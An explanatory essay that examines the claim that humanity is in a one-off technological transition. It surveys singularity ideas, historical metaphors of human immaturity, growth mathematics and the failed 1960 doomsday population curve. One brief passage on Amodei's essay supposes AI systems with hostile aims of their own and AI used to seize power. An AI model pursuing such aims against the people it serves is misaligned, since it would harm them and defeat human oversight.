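# Is humanity in a one-off transition, with today's civilisation as its childhood?

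## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

The transition claim is the view that today's civilisation is an immature stage of human history, that one decisive technological change will soon end that stage, and that life will improve rapidly afterwards. Its proponents often compare humanity to a child or an adolescent, and they regard war, poverty and bad government as growing pains. Theologians and philosophers made similar claims long before computers existed. In most current versions, artificial intelligence (AI) will bring about the change.

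The claim is a bundle of at least five parts, and each part could be true or false separately:

- The change happens once, and nothing comparable comes before or after it.
- The change is abrupt, taking years or a few decades.
- Technology causes it.
- Life improves quickly afterwards.
- Present disorder belongs to the stage before the change, and the change will end it.

A claim with several parts can't be more probable than its least probable part, and it is usually much less probable. Someone who gives each of the five parts here an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim a chance of about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The parts aren't independent, so the true figure would differ, but a person can still find every part plausible and have good reason to doubt the whole.

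One part of the claim, that the transition is abrupt, is easy to confuse with the idea that it will happen soon. Bostrom (2009) observes in *The Future of Humanity*, a philosopher's survey of long-run scenarios, that people who expect a sudden transition usually also expect it within a few decades, although the two beliefs are logically distinct. For example, a transition could begin in the year 4000 and take five years.

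Bostrom uses "technology" to mean all the useful information that people pass on through culture, including language, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings. By that definition, a better form of government is a technology, and almost any large change in human affairs would count as technological. The claim is only worth testing if "technology" means something narrower, such as machines and technical methods.

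The part of the claim about improvement also needs its own evidence. Bostrom avoids calling growth in technical capability "progress" because greater capability does not by definition make things better, even if the two have mostly gone together so far.

The part about disorder is a causal claim, though people seldom spell this out. For it to be true, something about the immature stage has to produce the disorder, and the change has to remove that cause. If wars come from rivalry between groups, and that rivalry continues after the change, then war was not a product of the immature stage.

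### Three meanings of "childhood"

The comparison with childhood can mean just that most of humanity's lifespan lies ahead. Bostrom puts the age of the species at roughly two hundred thousand years, so if it lasts another million years, it has lived about a sixth of its life. For this to be true, humanity only has to avoid dying out early, and none of the five parts has to hold. Humanity could be young in this sense even if it kept the same tools and went on fighting the same wars for the next million years.

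Other people mean that humanity's power has outrun its judgement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of technology's adolescence in roughly this sense. There is decent evidence for it. Bostrom notes that humans survived volcanoes and asteroid impacts for tens of thousands of years, and the largest extinction risks now come from human activity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. For the claim to be true in this sense, technology must be the source of the new power, and the gap between power and judgement must create some present danger. The change doesn't have to be sudden or happen only once. This version of the claim also gives no reason to expect quick improvement, since a further jump in power would widen the gap unless judgement grew as well.

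The most ambitious meaning is that humanity is growing towards a known adult form. This meaning makes the phrase "growing pains" comforting, because we know that a child's troubles pass. For it to be true, the change must happen once, as coming of age does, present disorder must belong to the earlier stage, and the later stage must be better. The change need not be abrupt, since children grow up gradually. This meaning is hard to support because nobody has watched another civilisation grow up, whereas we know what children become from watching other children.

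The closest thing to a definite adult form in the modern literature is technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has developed nearly all the technology that is physically possible and useful. Bostrom gives a reason to expect something like it. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false, because some capability might be too hard to reach even with endless effort, or nobody might ever happen to develop it. Even if it is true, humanity might not reach maturity, because the effort might stop.

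Even if the conjecture is true, it describes only the technology of an adult civilisation, which could still be cruel. Bostrom adds that what people do with their capabilities depends on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and institutions, choices, and luck.

### Growth with and without an end date

Writers on this subject often argue from growth curves, and two kinds get mixed up. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as a power of size, and the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Both curves in the table start from a size of 1 in year 0.

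| Size reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Exponential: year | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 8 | 100 | 300 | 25 | 175 |
| 16 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 | 187.5 |
| 32 | 100 | 500 | 6.25 | 193.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 199.8 |

Each doubling in the exponential series takes another 100 years, so the total waiting time grows without limit and the curve is finite at every date. In the hyperbolic series, the total waiting time, S, is 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on. The terms after the first add up to half of S, so S = 100 + S/2, which gives S = 200. Infinitely many doublings therefore happen before year 200. If t is the year, the hyperbolic curve in the table is 200/(200 − t) and the exponential one is 2^(t/100). In year 199, the hyperbolic quantity is 200 and the exponential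 one is just under 4.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are both cases of the equation dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), where x is the size and a is a positive constant. Growth is exponential when b = 0 and hyperbolic when b is above zero. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before. The table uses b = 1, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Doubling times can keep shrinking without growth ever reaching infinity. If successive doublings take 100, 50, 33, 25 and 20 years, and so on (100 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5...), growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but the total time increases without limit, so there is no date at which the curve becomes infinite. The term "super-exponential growth" covers both this case and hyperbolic growth, which does reach infinity at a finite date. A historian who finds that doublings have become shorter therefore has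 evidence of super-exponential growth, but would need to know how fast they shrink before naming a final year.

Year 200 in the table is a mathematical singularity, the date at which a model's curve goes to infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must have failed by then. The equation can't be used to predict what happens instead. The quantity could level off, crash or just grow very fast.

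The difference matters for AI because exponential growth is often too slow for a dramatic break. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs twenty. Most people who predict an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves them, have therefore assumed faster than exponential growth. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that such growth would have to continue across many orders of magnitude, whereas many fast-growing quantities slow down and flatten. This objection puts a burden of proof on people who predict the explosion, but it doesn't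 establish that AI progress in particular will flatten.

### What "singularity" has meant

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes human affairs so fast and so deeply that earlier patterns stop applying. No quantity has to become infinite. The usage goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark includes no date or mechanism, and it leaves open whether life would be better afterwards.

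The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

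Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress, which on its own would only produce a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb. The superhuman minds might be computers, whole networks, people closely linked to computers, or biologically improved humans. Vinge said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. When they arrived, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He thought human extinction was one possible result, and not necessarily the most frightening.

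These ideas share a word but are not fully compatible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2007, separated three schools. One expects technology to follow smooth curves that allow fairly precise forecasts. Another, Vinge's, holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. The third, which follows Good, expects a runaway feedback loop. The mild forms of these views support each other, but the strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends a smooth curve to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, is denying both that smarter minds are unpredictable and that a runaway feedback loop will occur.

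The same conflict affects the transition claim, since a person can hardly believe both that the future is unknowable and that life will quickly improve. If nobody can foresee what follows a singularity, nobody can foresee that life will get better or know the adult form that humanity is supposed to be growing into.

The most careful attempt at a common definition is *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), in which the computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues collected essays from supporters and critics. They found that every account of the singularity combined acceleration with discontinuity. Acceleration means faster and faster growth in some quantity, such as intelligence, economic output or computing power per dollar. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, whether it lasts hours or decades. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) added superintelligence, meaning minds so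 far beyond ours that IQ scores would no longer measure anything useful.

A person can accept some of the three elements and reject others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he thinks the next step need be no more important on a cosmic scale than earlier rises in complexity. He is in effect denying that the change happens only once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, but he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. By the standard of Eden and colleagues, such a curve would count as acceleration but not as a singularity.

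The definition includes neither improvement nor the end of disorder, so a complete technological singularity could happen while those two parts of the transition claim remained false. Eden also distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds, which writers tend to describe as a threat to human existence, from one in which people enhance themselves and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Many hopeful versions of the transition claim take their cause from the AI story and their happy ending from the enhancement story, so they need to argue that this cause would lead to that ending.

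### Four futures

Bostrom sorts the long-run possibilities into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and a posthuman condition.

Much of the transition claim would be true even if humanity went extinct. A sudden technological disaster that killed everyone would happen once and end human disorder, but it wouldn't bring the improvement the claim also requires. Evidence that a huge change is coming therefore isn't yet evidence that the change will be for the better.

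In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls, recovers and falls again indefinitely. No change is then decisive, and disorder returns in every cycle. Bostrom finds this unlikely over long periods. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill the species, and each cycle brings some chance that humanity leaves the pattern, either by advancing beyond it or by going extinct. If that chance is 5% per cycle, the probability of the pattern lasting fifty cycles is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8%. The argument fails only if the chance of leaving shrinks towards zero fast enough.

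A permanent plateau in technology would most directly make the transition claim false. Technology would level off near today's level or somewhat above it, without any decisive change, though ordinary growth might make life much better before then. Bostrom doubts that humanity has reached its final condition in the middle of the fastest change in recorded history, and he considers what could stop development permanently. The laws of physics don't appear to rule out further progress. Technical difficulty would have to block biology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once. A deliberate halt would have to cover the whole world and last tens of thousands of years. These are good arguments against a permanent plateau, but they are much weaker against a two-century plateau, which would still outlast everyone now alive.

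The remaining possibility is a posthuman condition, which Bostrom defines as having at least one of these features: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of the population with mental abilities far beyond the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people sense, psychological suffering becoming rare, or some change of similar depth. Only the item about suffering directly measures how well life goes, so a population of more than a trillion would qualify even if everyone were miserable. Bostrom describes a sudden and a gradual route to this condition, and only the sudden one fits the transition claim.

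The longer the period considered, the less likely technological civilisation is to stay within the narrow band we call the human condition, and the higher the cumulative chance of both extinction and posthumanity. This reasoning doesn't show that the change is near, since someone could accept all of it and still expect the change in ten thousand years.

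## Who has called humanity immature, and what became of their predictions?

Comparing the human race to a growing person became common in European writing in the eighteenth century. Schlanger, in *The Childhood of Mankind*, a study of French and German uses of the metaphor, finds that writers usually counted three or four ages, from childhood to maturity or old age. Many considered ancient or distant peoples children and their own society mature. The writers relevant to the transition claim considered their own society immature. Most of them also said what would end this immaturity, so we can compare some of their predictions with what happened.

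### Maturity as a promise

The German playwright Gotthold Ephraim Lessing, in *The Education of the Human Race* (1780), treated the history of religion as a course of schooling. He argued that revelation teaches humanity what it could eventually work out for itself, but sooner, as a teacher does for pupils. God taught the ancient Israelites as children, through rewards and punishments in this life. Christianity suited a youth, who could act for the sake of a life after death. Mature people will do right because it is right and will need no reward. Lessing had no doubt that this stage would arrive: "It will assuredly come!" He reasoned that all education has a goal and that God can't be a worse teacher than a human schoolmaster. Without a divine teacher, his argument gives no reason to expect the final stage.

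Lessing set no date for humanity's maturity and criticised people who did. Some medieval Christians, followers of the abbot Joachim of Fiore, had expected a final age of the world to begin in 1260, and the Franciscan chronicler Salimbene gave up the belief after the year passed. Lessing thought such enthusiasts were right that a new age would come but expected it too soon, because they wanted to see within their own lives what nature takes thousands of years to do. Because he gave no date, no event could count against his own prediction. He also saw that the scheme was unfair to everyone who lives before the mature age, since they miss it, and he tentatively suggested that each person might live many times.

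Four years later the philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, called his contemporaries immature in the legal sense, like minors who need a guardian, because they couldn't use their own understanding without someone else's direction. He called this immaturity "self-incurred" because people lacked courage and found it easier to let a book, a pastor or a doctor decide for them. On this view immaturity is a bad habit that adults won't outgrow through time alone. Kant's remedy was freedom to argue in public. An army officer, for example, has to obey orders on duty but should be free to publish criticism of the army. Kant thought a public with that freedom would almost inevitably enlighten itself, though slowly, whereas a revolution could remove a despot without changing how people think.

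Kant gave no date either. He credited Frederick the Great of Prussia with allowing free argument about religion, but Frederick died in 1786, and in 1794 the next king's government reprimanded Kant for his own writings on religion. Kant promised to stop writing about it. His remedy for immaturity was free public argument, and far more people can read, publish and argue now than in 1784. But he offered no measure of maturity, so nobody can say how far the remedy has worked.

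Charles Fourier, a French commercial clerk and self-taught social theorist, was much less cautious. In *Theory of the Four Movements* (1808), he predicted that humanity would last about 80,000 years, with roughly 5,000 years of disordered childhood, 70,000 of harmony and 5,000 of disordered old age. He had at first given harmony only 60,000 years, and he didn't base any of these figures on evidence about societies. The historian Eva Johach traces the scheme to the cosmology and natural history of the time, which increasingly held that the Earth was very old.

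Fourier's *Course of the Social Movement*, a manuscript of 1827, divides humanity's career into thirty-two periods, and most of its figures are consistent. Four unhappy societies (savagery, patriarchy, barbarism and civilisation) fill eight of the periods, because humanity goes through them again in reverse. They last only about 4,000 years in humanity's childhood and 2,000 in its old age, or 7.5% of the total. Fourier also believed that civilisation had lasted 2,500 years too long because the thinkers of Athens, in its heyday, had failed to look for the way out. That figure fits badly, since Athens was at its height only about 2,300 years before he wrote.

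Those surplus years also weaken Fourier's comparison with childhood. In *Of Transitions*, a manuscript of 1826, he likened the unhappy societies to the illnesses of a person who is sick in infancy and extreme old age but healthy for most of life. Yet by his own figures, more than half of the disorder so far was an avoidable mistake. It would continue until somebody found the right theory, whereas growing pains go away as a child grows.

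Fourier, who regarded the theory as his own, wanted people to live in communities of roughly 1,600 and work in small groups that matched their tastes, so that work attracted them. In *Civilization in Historical Perspective*, a chapter of a modern selection from his writings, he predicts that this order will spread "suddenly and spontaneously" to the whole human race, letting humanity skip two intermediate stages. In the 1827 manuscript he estimated that one of these stages would take more than a century to set up and the other at least twelve to fifteen years, while full harmony would spread like lightning after a successful trial. He advised going straight for harmony because everyone prefers immense and sudden happiness to a modest, delayed kind, but that preference isn't evidence that the leap is possible.

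Early in his career Fourier offered the ruler of France the honour of leading humanity out of "social chaos". He called war especially deplorable at that moment because a single administration would soon run the globe, but the Napoleonic Wars went on until 1815. Followers started a trial community at Condé-sur-Vesgre, west of Paris, in 1832, and it soon collapsed. Americans founded more than two dozen others in the 1840s. The North American Phalanx in New Jersey, one of the most durable, lasted about twelve years. Poulat writes in the encyclopedia entry *Fourier, Charles* that the movement was a real force in French politics for some years and had a direct link to the later cooperative movement. But Fourier had predicted that one successful community would convert the world, and in two centuries nobody has produced one. His defenders can say that the trials were too small and too poor, and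 Fourier himself disowned the French one.

Fourier also took the comparison with a human life further than most people do, extending it to old age and death. He therefore expected harmony to wear out and humanity to slide back through civilisation and barbarism before it died. If he was right, the change to harmony would be neither final nor unique.

Karl Marx admired Fourier's attacks on civilisation but rejected his blueprints. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he placed everything up to and including capitalism in the "prehistory of human society", a stage in which classes with opposed interests fight over production. In Marx's account, unlike Lessing's, Kant's or Fourier's, technology drives the change. Tools, machines and skills improve until the existing rules of ownership hold them back, and a period of social revolution then replaces those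 rules. Marx expected capitalism to be the last order to set classes against each other, because its industry would create the material means of ending the conflict.

Marx gave no date in the preface. Parties that followed him took power in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949, both mostly farming countries, rather than in the industrial economies where his mechanism implied revolution would come. Conflict between rulers and ruled continued under the new governments, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A defender can answer that capitalism is still developing its productive forces, since Marx also wrote that no social order disappears before it has developed all those it has room for. But a defender could say this in any year in which capitalism survives, so a theory defended this way has no value as a forecast.

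### Keynes and the year 2030

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes made predictions with numbers and a date. Writing at the start of the Great Depression, when many people thought the age of rapid progress was over, he argued that Britain was suffering from "growing-pains", not the rheumatism of old age. He expected compound growth in capital and technical efficiency to end the struggle for subsistence, which had occupied humans and every other species since life began. If capital grew by 2% a year, it would multiply about sevenfold in a century, and technical efficiency in industry was rising by more than 1% a year.

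In 1930 Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Depending on how one adjusts for prices, real income per head is now four to six times its 1930 level in Britain and five to eight times in the United States, so both countries reached his range before the deadline.

The forecast did well even though its conditions failed. Keynes had said that the economic problem might be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and world population has since grown from about two billion to more than eight billion. Long-run growth in the rich countries was more resilient than he had feared.

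His forecast about work has fared much worse. Keynes suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly to share out the little work that would remain, because he thought most people would be unhappy with none. He had some grounds for expecting shorter hours, since the full-time American working week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and it kept falling, to just under 39 by 1970. But another fall of the same size would still have left a 25-hour week in 2030, so Keynes was predicting a faster decline. Germans, who work some of the shortest hours in the rich world, work about 1,340 hours a year, or 26 a week averaged over the whole year. Americans average about 35 on the same basis.

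Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts much of the blame on distribution, because the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since working hours stopped falling in the 1980s. This can't be the whole explanation, because the well-off could afford a fifteen-hour week and most of them don't work one. Another possible reason lies in Keynes's own distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and the desire to be ahead of others, which may have no limit. He expected people to turn to other pursuits once they had met their absolute needs. Perhaps he underestimated how much of the economy would serve the desire to be ahead, or how many people like their jobs.

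Keynes therefore predicted growth well by extending a steady rate, but he was poor at predicting what people would do with the money. He also expected them to come to see the love of money as a disease, which hasn't happened. This record is a reason to be wary of inferring a better life directly from a forecast of greater wealth.

Keynes supports the transition claim less than his talk of growing pains suggests. He called the coming change the greatest ever in the material conditions of human life, but rejected the idea that it would be abrupt, writing that it would "all happen gradually, not as a catastrophe". He also doubted that it was unprecedented, because he thought an age of invention comparable to his own must have occurred before recorded history, when people acquired fire, language, the plough and the wheel.

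### Maturity as a test

None of these five writers thought humanity might permanently fail to grow up. Keynes thought war or population growth could slow the approach to abundance. Fourier thought ignorance had delayed harmony by thousands of years, and Marx expected defeats along the way.

Nuclear weapons made a permanent failure easy to imagine. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "technological adolescence" for the period in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to live with that power. In *Cosmos* (1980) he argued that a radio signal from another civilisation would be valuable even before anyone decoded it, because it would prove that somebody had survived this period. Sagan gave no date for the end of adolescence, and he thought humanity might not reach it. Unlike Lessing and Fourier, he separated what makes the stage dangerous, which is technology,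 from what ends it, which is a change in behaviour.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord dated the start of the period to 16 July 1945, the day of the first atomic test. He notes that if a typical species' lifespan were scaled to eighty years, humanity would be about sixteen, old enough to get into serious trouble. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He proposes making humanity safe first, then taking a long period of reflection to decide what it should become.

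In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compared humanity to a reckless teenager. Teenagers can die taking stupid risks, such as climbing buildings for fun, as MacAskill says he did. They also make choices, such as what to study, that shape the decades that follow. Humanity could likewise die young, or it could survive but permanently commit itself to bad values. The older theories did not allow for the second kind of failure, because they defined maturity as good.

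Dario Amodei of Anthropic has applied the idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn, *Fortune*, 2026). The essay begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei believes that humanity is entering a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage", and he finds it deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

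The power would come from what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a datacentre: millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He lists five dangers. The systems might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause mass destruction, or a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even peaceful systems could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change could destabilise societies in ways that nobody foresees. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, described the adulthood that might follow.

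Amodei thought such systems could be one to two years away, though possibly much further. His main reasons were that AI had improved steadily for a decade and already wrote much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next system. The early end of his window falls in January 2027, so it is too soon to judge the prediction. He called the odds of success good if people act decisively and carefully, whereas Lessing's hope was unconditional.

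Amodei gives too little support for the word "inevitable". He runs one of the companies building the technology, and it suits such a company if people think nobody can stop the process. On the other hand, a chief executive has little commercial reason to list the ways the product could end in disaster. Amodei also claims more than he can know with the phrase "rite of passage". Adults who have been through such rites run them, and nearly all the young people pass. He is aware of the gap, since he wishes he had the aliens' answer.

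The claim that humanity faces a dangerous test is harder to check against history than the promise that it will mature. Humanity has survived for about eighty years since the first atomic bomb, but a species with a one-in-six risk of catastrophe every century would have about an 86% chance of getting through eighty years. Our survival therefore fits both a fairly dangerous adolescence and a safe one. The claim also offers no comfort, because it gives us a reason to prepare for the test but no reason to expect that we will pass.

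### One caterpillar

All these comparisons are hard to test because nobody has watched another civilisation grow up. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories that claim to have found a law of historical development. He argued that someone who watches a single caterpillar, however carefully, can't predict that it will turn into a butterfly. We can predict it because people have watched other caterpillars. The development of human society is a single process, so nobody can test a supposed law of its stages on another example.

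Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds whenever its conditions are met, while a trend is something that has been happening for a while. A trend that has lasted for thousands of years can stop within a decade if the conditions behind it change. On this view, a historian who lists three ages of humanity and predicts a fourth is treating a trend as a law.

The best reply is that we can study a mechanism without a second complete case. A biologist who had never seen a butterfly could dissect a caterpillar and find small clusters of cells that develop into wings and legs. There is only one Earth, but in 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius used other scientists' measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs heat to work out that more of it would warm the planet. This reply is compatible with Popper's own view, since he accepted that people can explain a trend by laws and particular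 conditions, and objected to those who forget the conditions.

Popper also argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. This argument is sound against detailed forecasts but weaker against forecasts of broad quantities. Keynes, for example, got the growth of income roughly right without knowing about transistors or antibiotics.

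So Popper's objection defeats arguments based only on the life cycle, but a claim about AI can survive it if independent evidence supports each step of the proposed mechanism. For example, people can measure whether automating research speeds it up, and by how much, without observing another civilisation.

Without a mechanism, people can't tell which age they are in. Fourier placed humanity in its childhood, but he thought the civilisation of France and England was past its prime and moving towards decrepitude, citing rising public debt as a symptom. Keynes attributed the slump to growth, while the pessimists he opposed attributed it to old age. Unemployment and debt are consistent with either explanation.

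### Whole peoples as children

European writers could seem to get more cases by arranging living societies in a line and treating the others as earlier versions of their own. Schlanger describes how eighteenth-century Europeans saw peoples of their own time as belonging to Europe's past. Fourier also assigned nations of his day to savage, patriarchal, barbarian and civilised stages, with open contempt for the Chinese. This method assumes that all societies follow the same path, which is what it should test. If China is on a separate path, it can't provide evidence about an earlier point on Europe's. Schlanger also finds that these theories had little to do with real children. Their typical "child" was an imaginary adult with no experience who is overwhelmed by his first sunrise, although anyone who grows up under the sun is used to it.

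The ranking had political uses, because people think that adults should make decisions for children. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the best-known example. Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He did not apply this principle to children or to "backward" societies, in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", meaning legally under age. He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern such peoples, provided that it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India.

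The rulers themselves decided whether they had met Mill's conditions. He gave no date, and no test that a people could pass to show it had come of age. India became independent in 1947, eighty-eight years after the book appeared. The same thinking entered international law in 1919, when the Covenant of the League of Nations placed former German and Ottoman territories under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", on the ground that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves. South Africa took over what is now Namibia on these terms and kept control until 1990.

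Sagan, Ord, MacAskill and Amodei call the whole species young, themselves included, and so avoid ranking one people above another. The problem of ranking returns if anyone proposes that a wiser group should hold some dangerous power until everyone else has grown up. Kant described the problem with such guardianship in 1784, when he wrote that guardians warn their wards how dangerous it is to walk alone, and the wards never learn to walk.

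## Does the long record of growth point to a break?

Popper warned in 1957 against mistaking a trend for a law. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) extended the trend in world population until it reached infinity, on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Most later arguments that long-run growth points to a coming break share the paper's central idea, that growth feeds on itself.

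### An equation for doomsday

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite about humans. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at producing food and avoiding hazards, and its percentage growth rate would then rise with its size.

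Let N be the population and t the year. Suppose the percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so that doubling the population doubles the rate. Then dN/dt = c·N², where c is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth with b = 1.

The equation is easiest to solve by tracking 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²)·dN/dt, which equals −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero in some year T. Then 1/N = c(T − t), so N = 1/(c(T − t)), and the population goes to infinity as t approaches T.

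The paper fitted a slightly more general curve, N = K/(T − t)^k, to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had T = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years and K = 179 billion. The exponent k was 0.990 ± 0.009, so close to 1 that the simple version is almost exact. The typical (root mean square) error was about 7%.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The exact day was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

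The table compares the fitted curve with later estimates of what happened. The economist Michael Kremer collected the estimates up to 1990 in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the rest are from the United Nations (UN).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1750 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
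| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the paper ridiculous, but population stayed slightly above the curve for three decades after publication and fell below it only in the 1990s. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987.

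The actual growth rate fell below the fitted curve's rate in the mid-1970s, almost twenty years before the total fell below the curve. The curve's percentage growth rate in any year is k/(T − t), which comes to 1.5% in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth averaged 2.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the equation still worked long after the growth rate had stopped rising as the equation requires.

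Von Foerster and colleagues' forecast required population to double infinitely many times in the 69 years after 1958, though on their curve it had doubled only about five times since the year 1. They considered the extrapolation short because 2026 was only about 4% beyond the period their data covered. The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error. If the curve reached infinity in 2032, at the late end of the range, it would put more than 30 billion people on Earth now.

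Von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite. Time (1960) reported that he used the equation to draw attention to a problem he thought was real, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, also reads his paper as tongue-in-cheek. The paper recommended a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate, and suggested measures such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). China and, for a time, India used coercion to reduce births, but in most countries people chose smaller families without any such mechanism.

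### How falling birth rates broke the curve

Demographers call what happened the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve. Birth rates stay high for a while, so population grows quickly. Then birth rates fall too, and growth slows. The explosion that von Foerster saw came mostly from more children surviving, not from people having more babies.

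Kremer lists several reasons why parents have fewer children as incomes rise. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, particularly as women's pay rises relative to men's. Parents also spend more on educating each child, and support between the generations changes. Income isn't the whole explanation, though. Births per woman in Bangladesh fell from more than six to about two while the country was still poor, helped by contraception and better schooling for girls.

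Cohen said in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The average number of children per woman worldwide has dropped from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He finds that population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BC, taking nearly three thousand years to triple, and then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1700. He finds the fast hyperbolic growth that von Foerster had seen in the whole Christian era only after 1700, and his fit to it has a mathematical singularity in 2030. Since 2000, population has fallen below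 this curve too.

Yakovenko argues that the singularity will turn into a peak. His formula replaces T − t with √((T − t)² + τ²), which is never smaller than τ, so the population stays finite. With τ at 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030.

The UN's central projection instead has population rising to 10.3 billion in 2084. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) still gave this as the latest projection in October 2026. In the UN's low-birth scenario, population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion by 2056. They also estimate that births in 2026 have probably fallen below the level that keeps a population steady, as APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже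 уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports.

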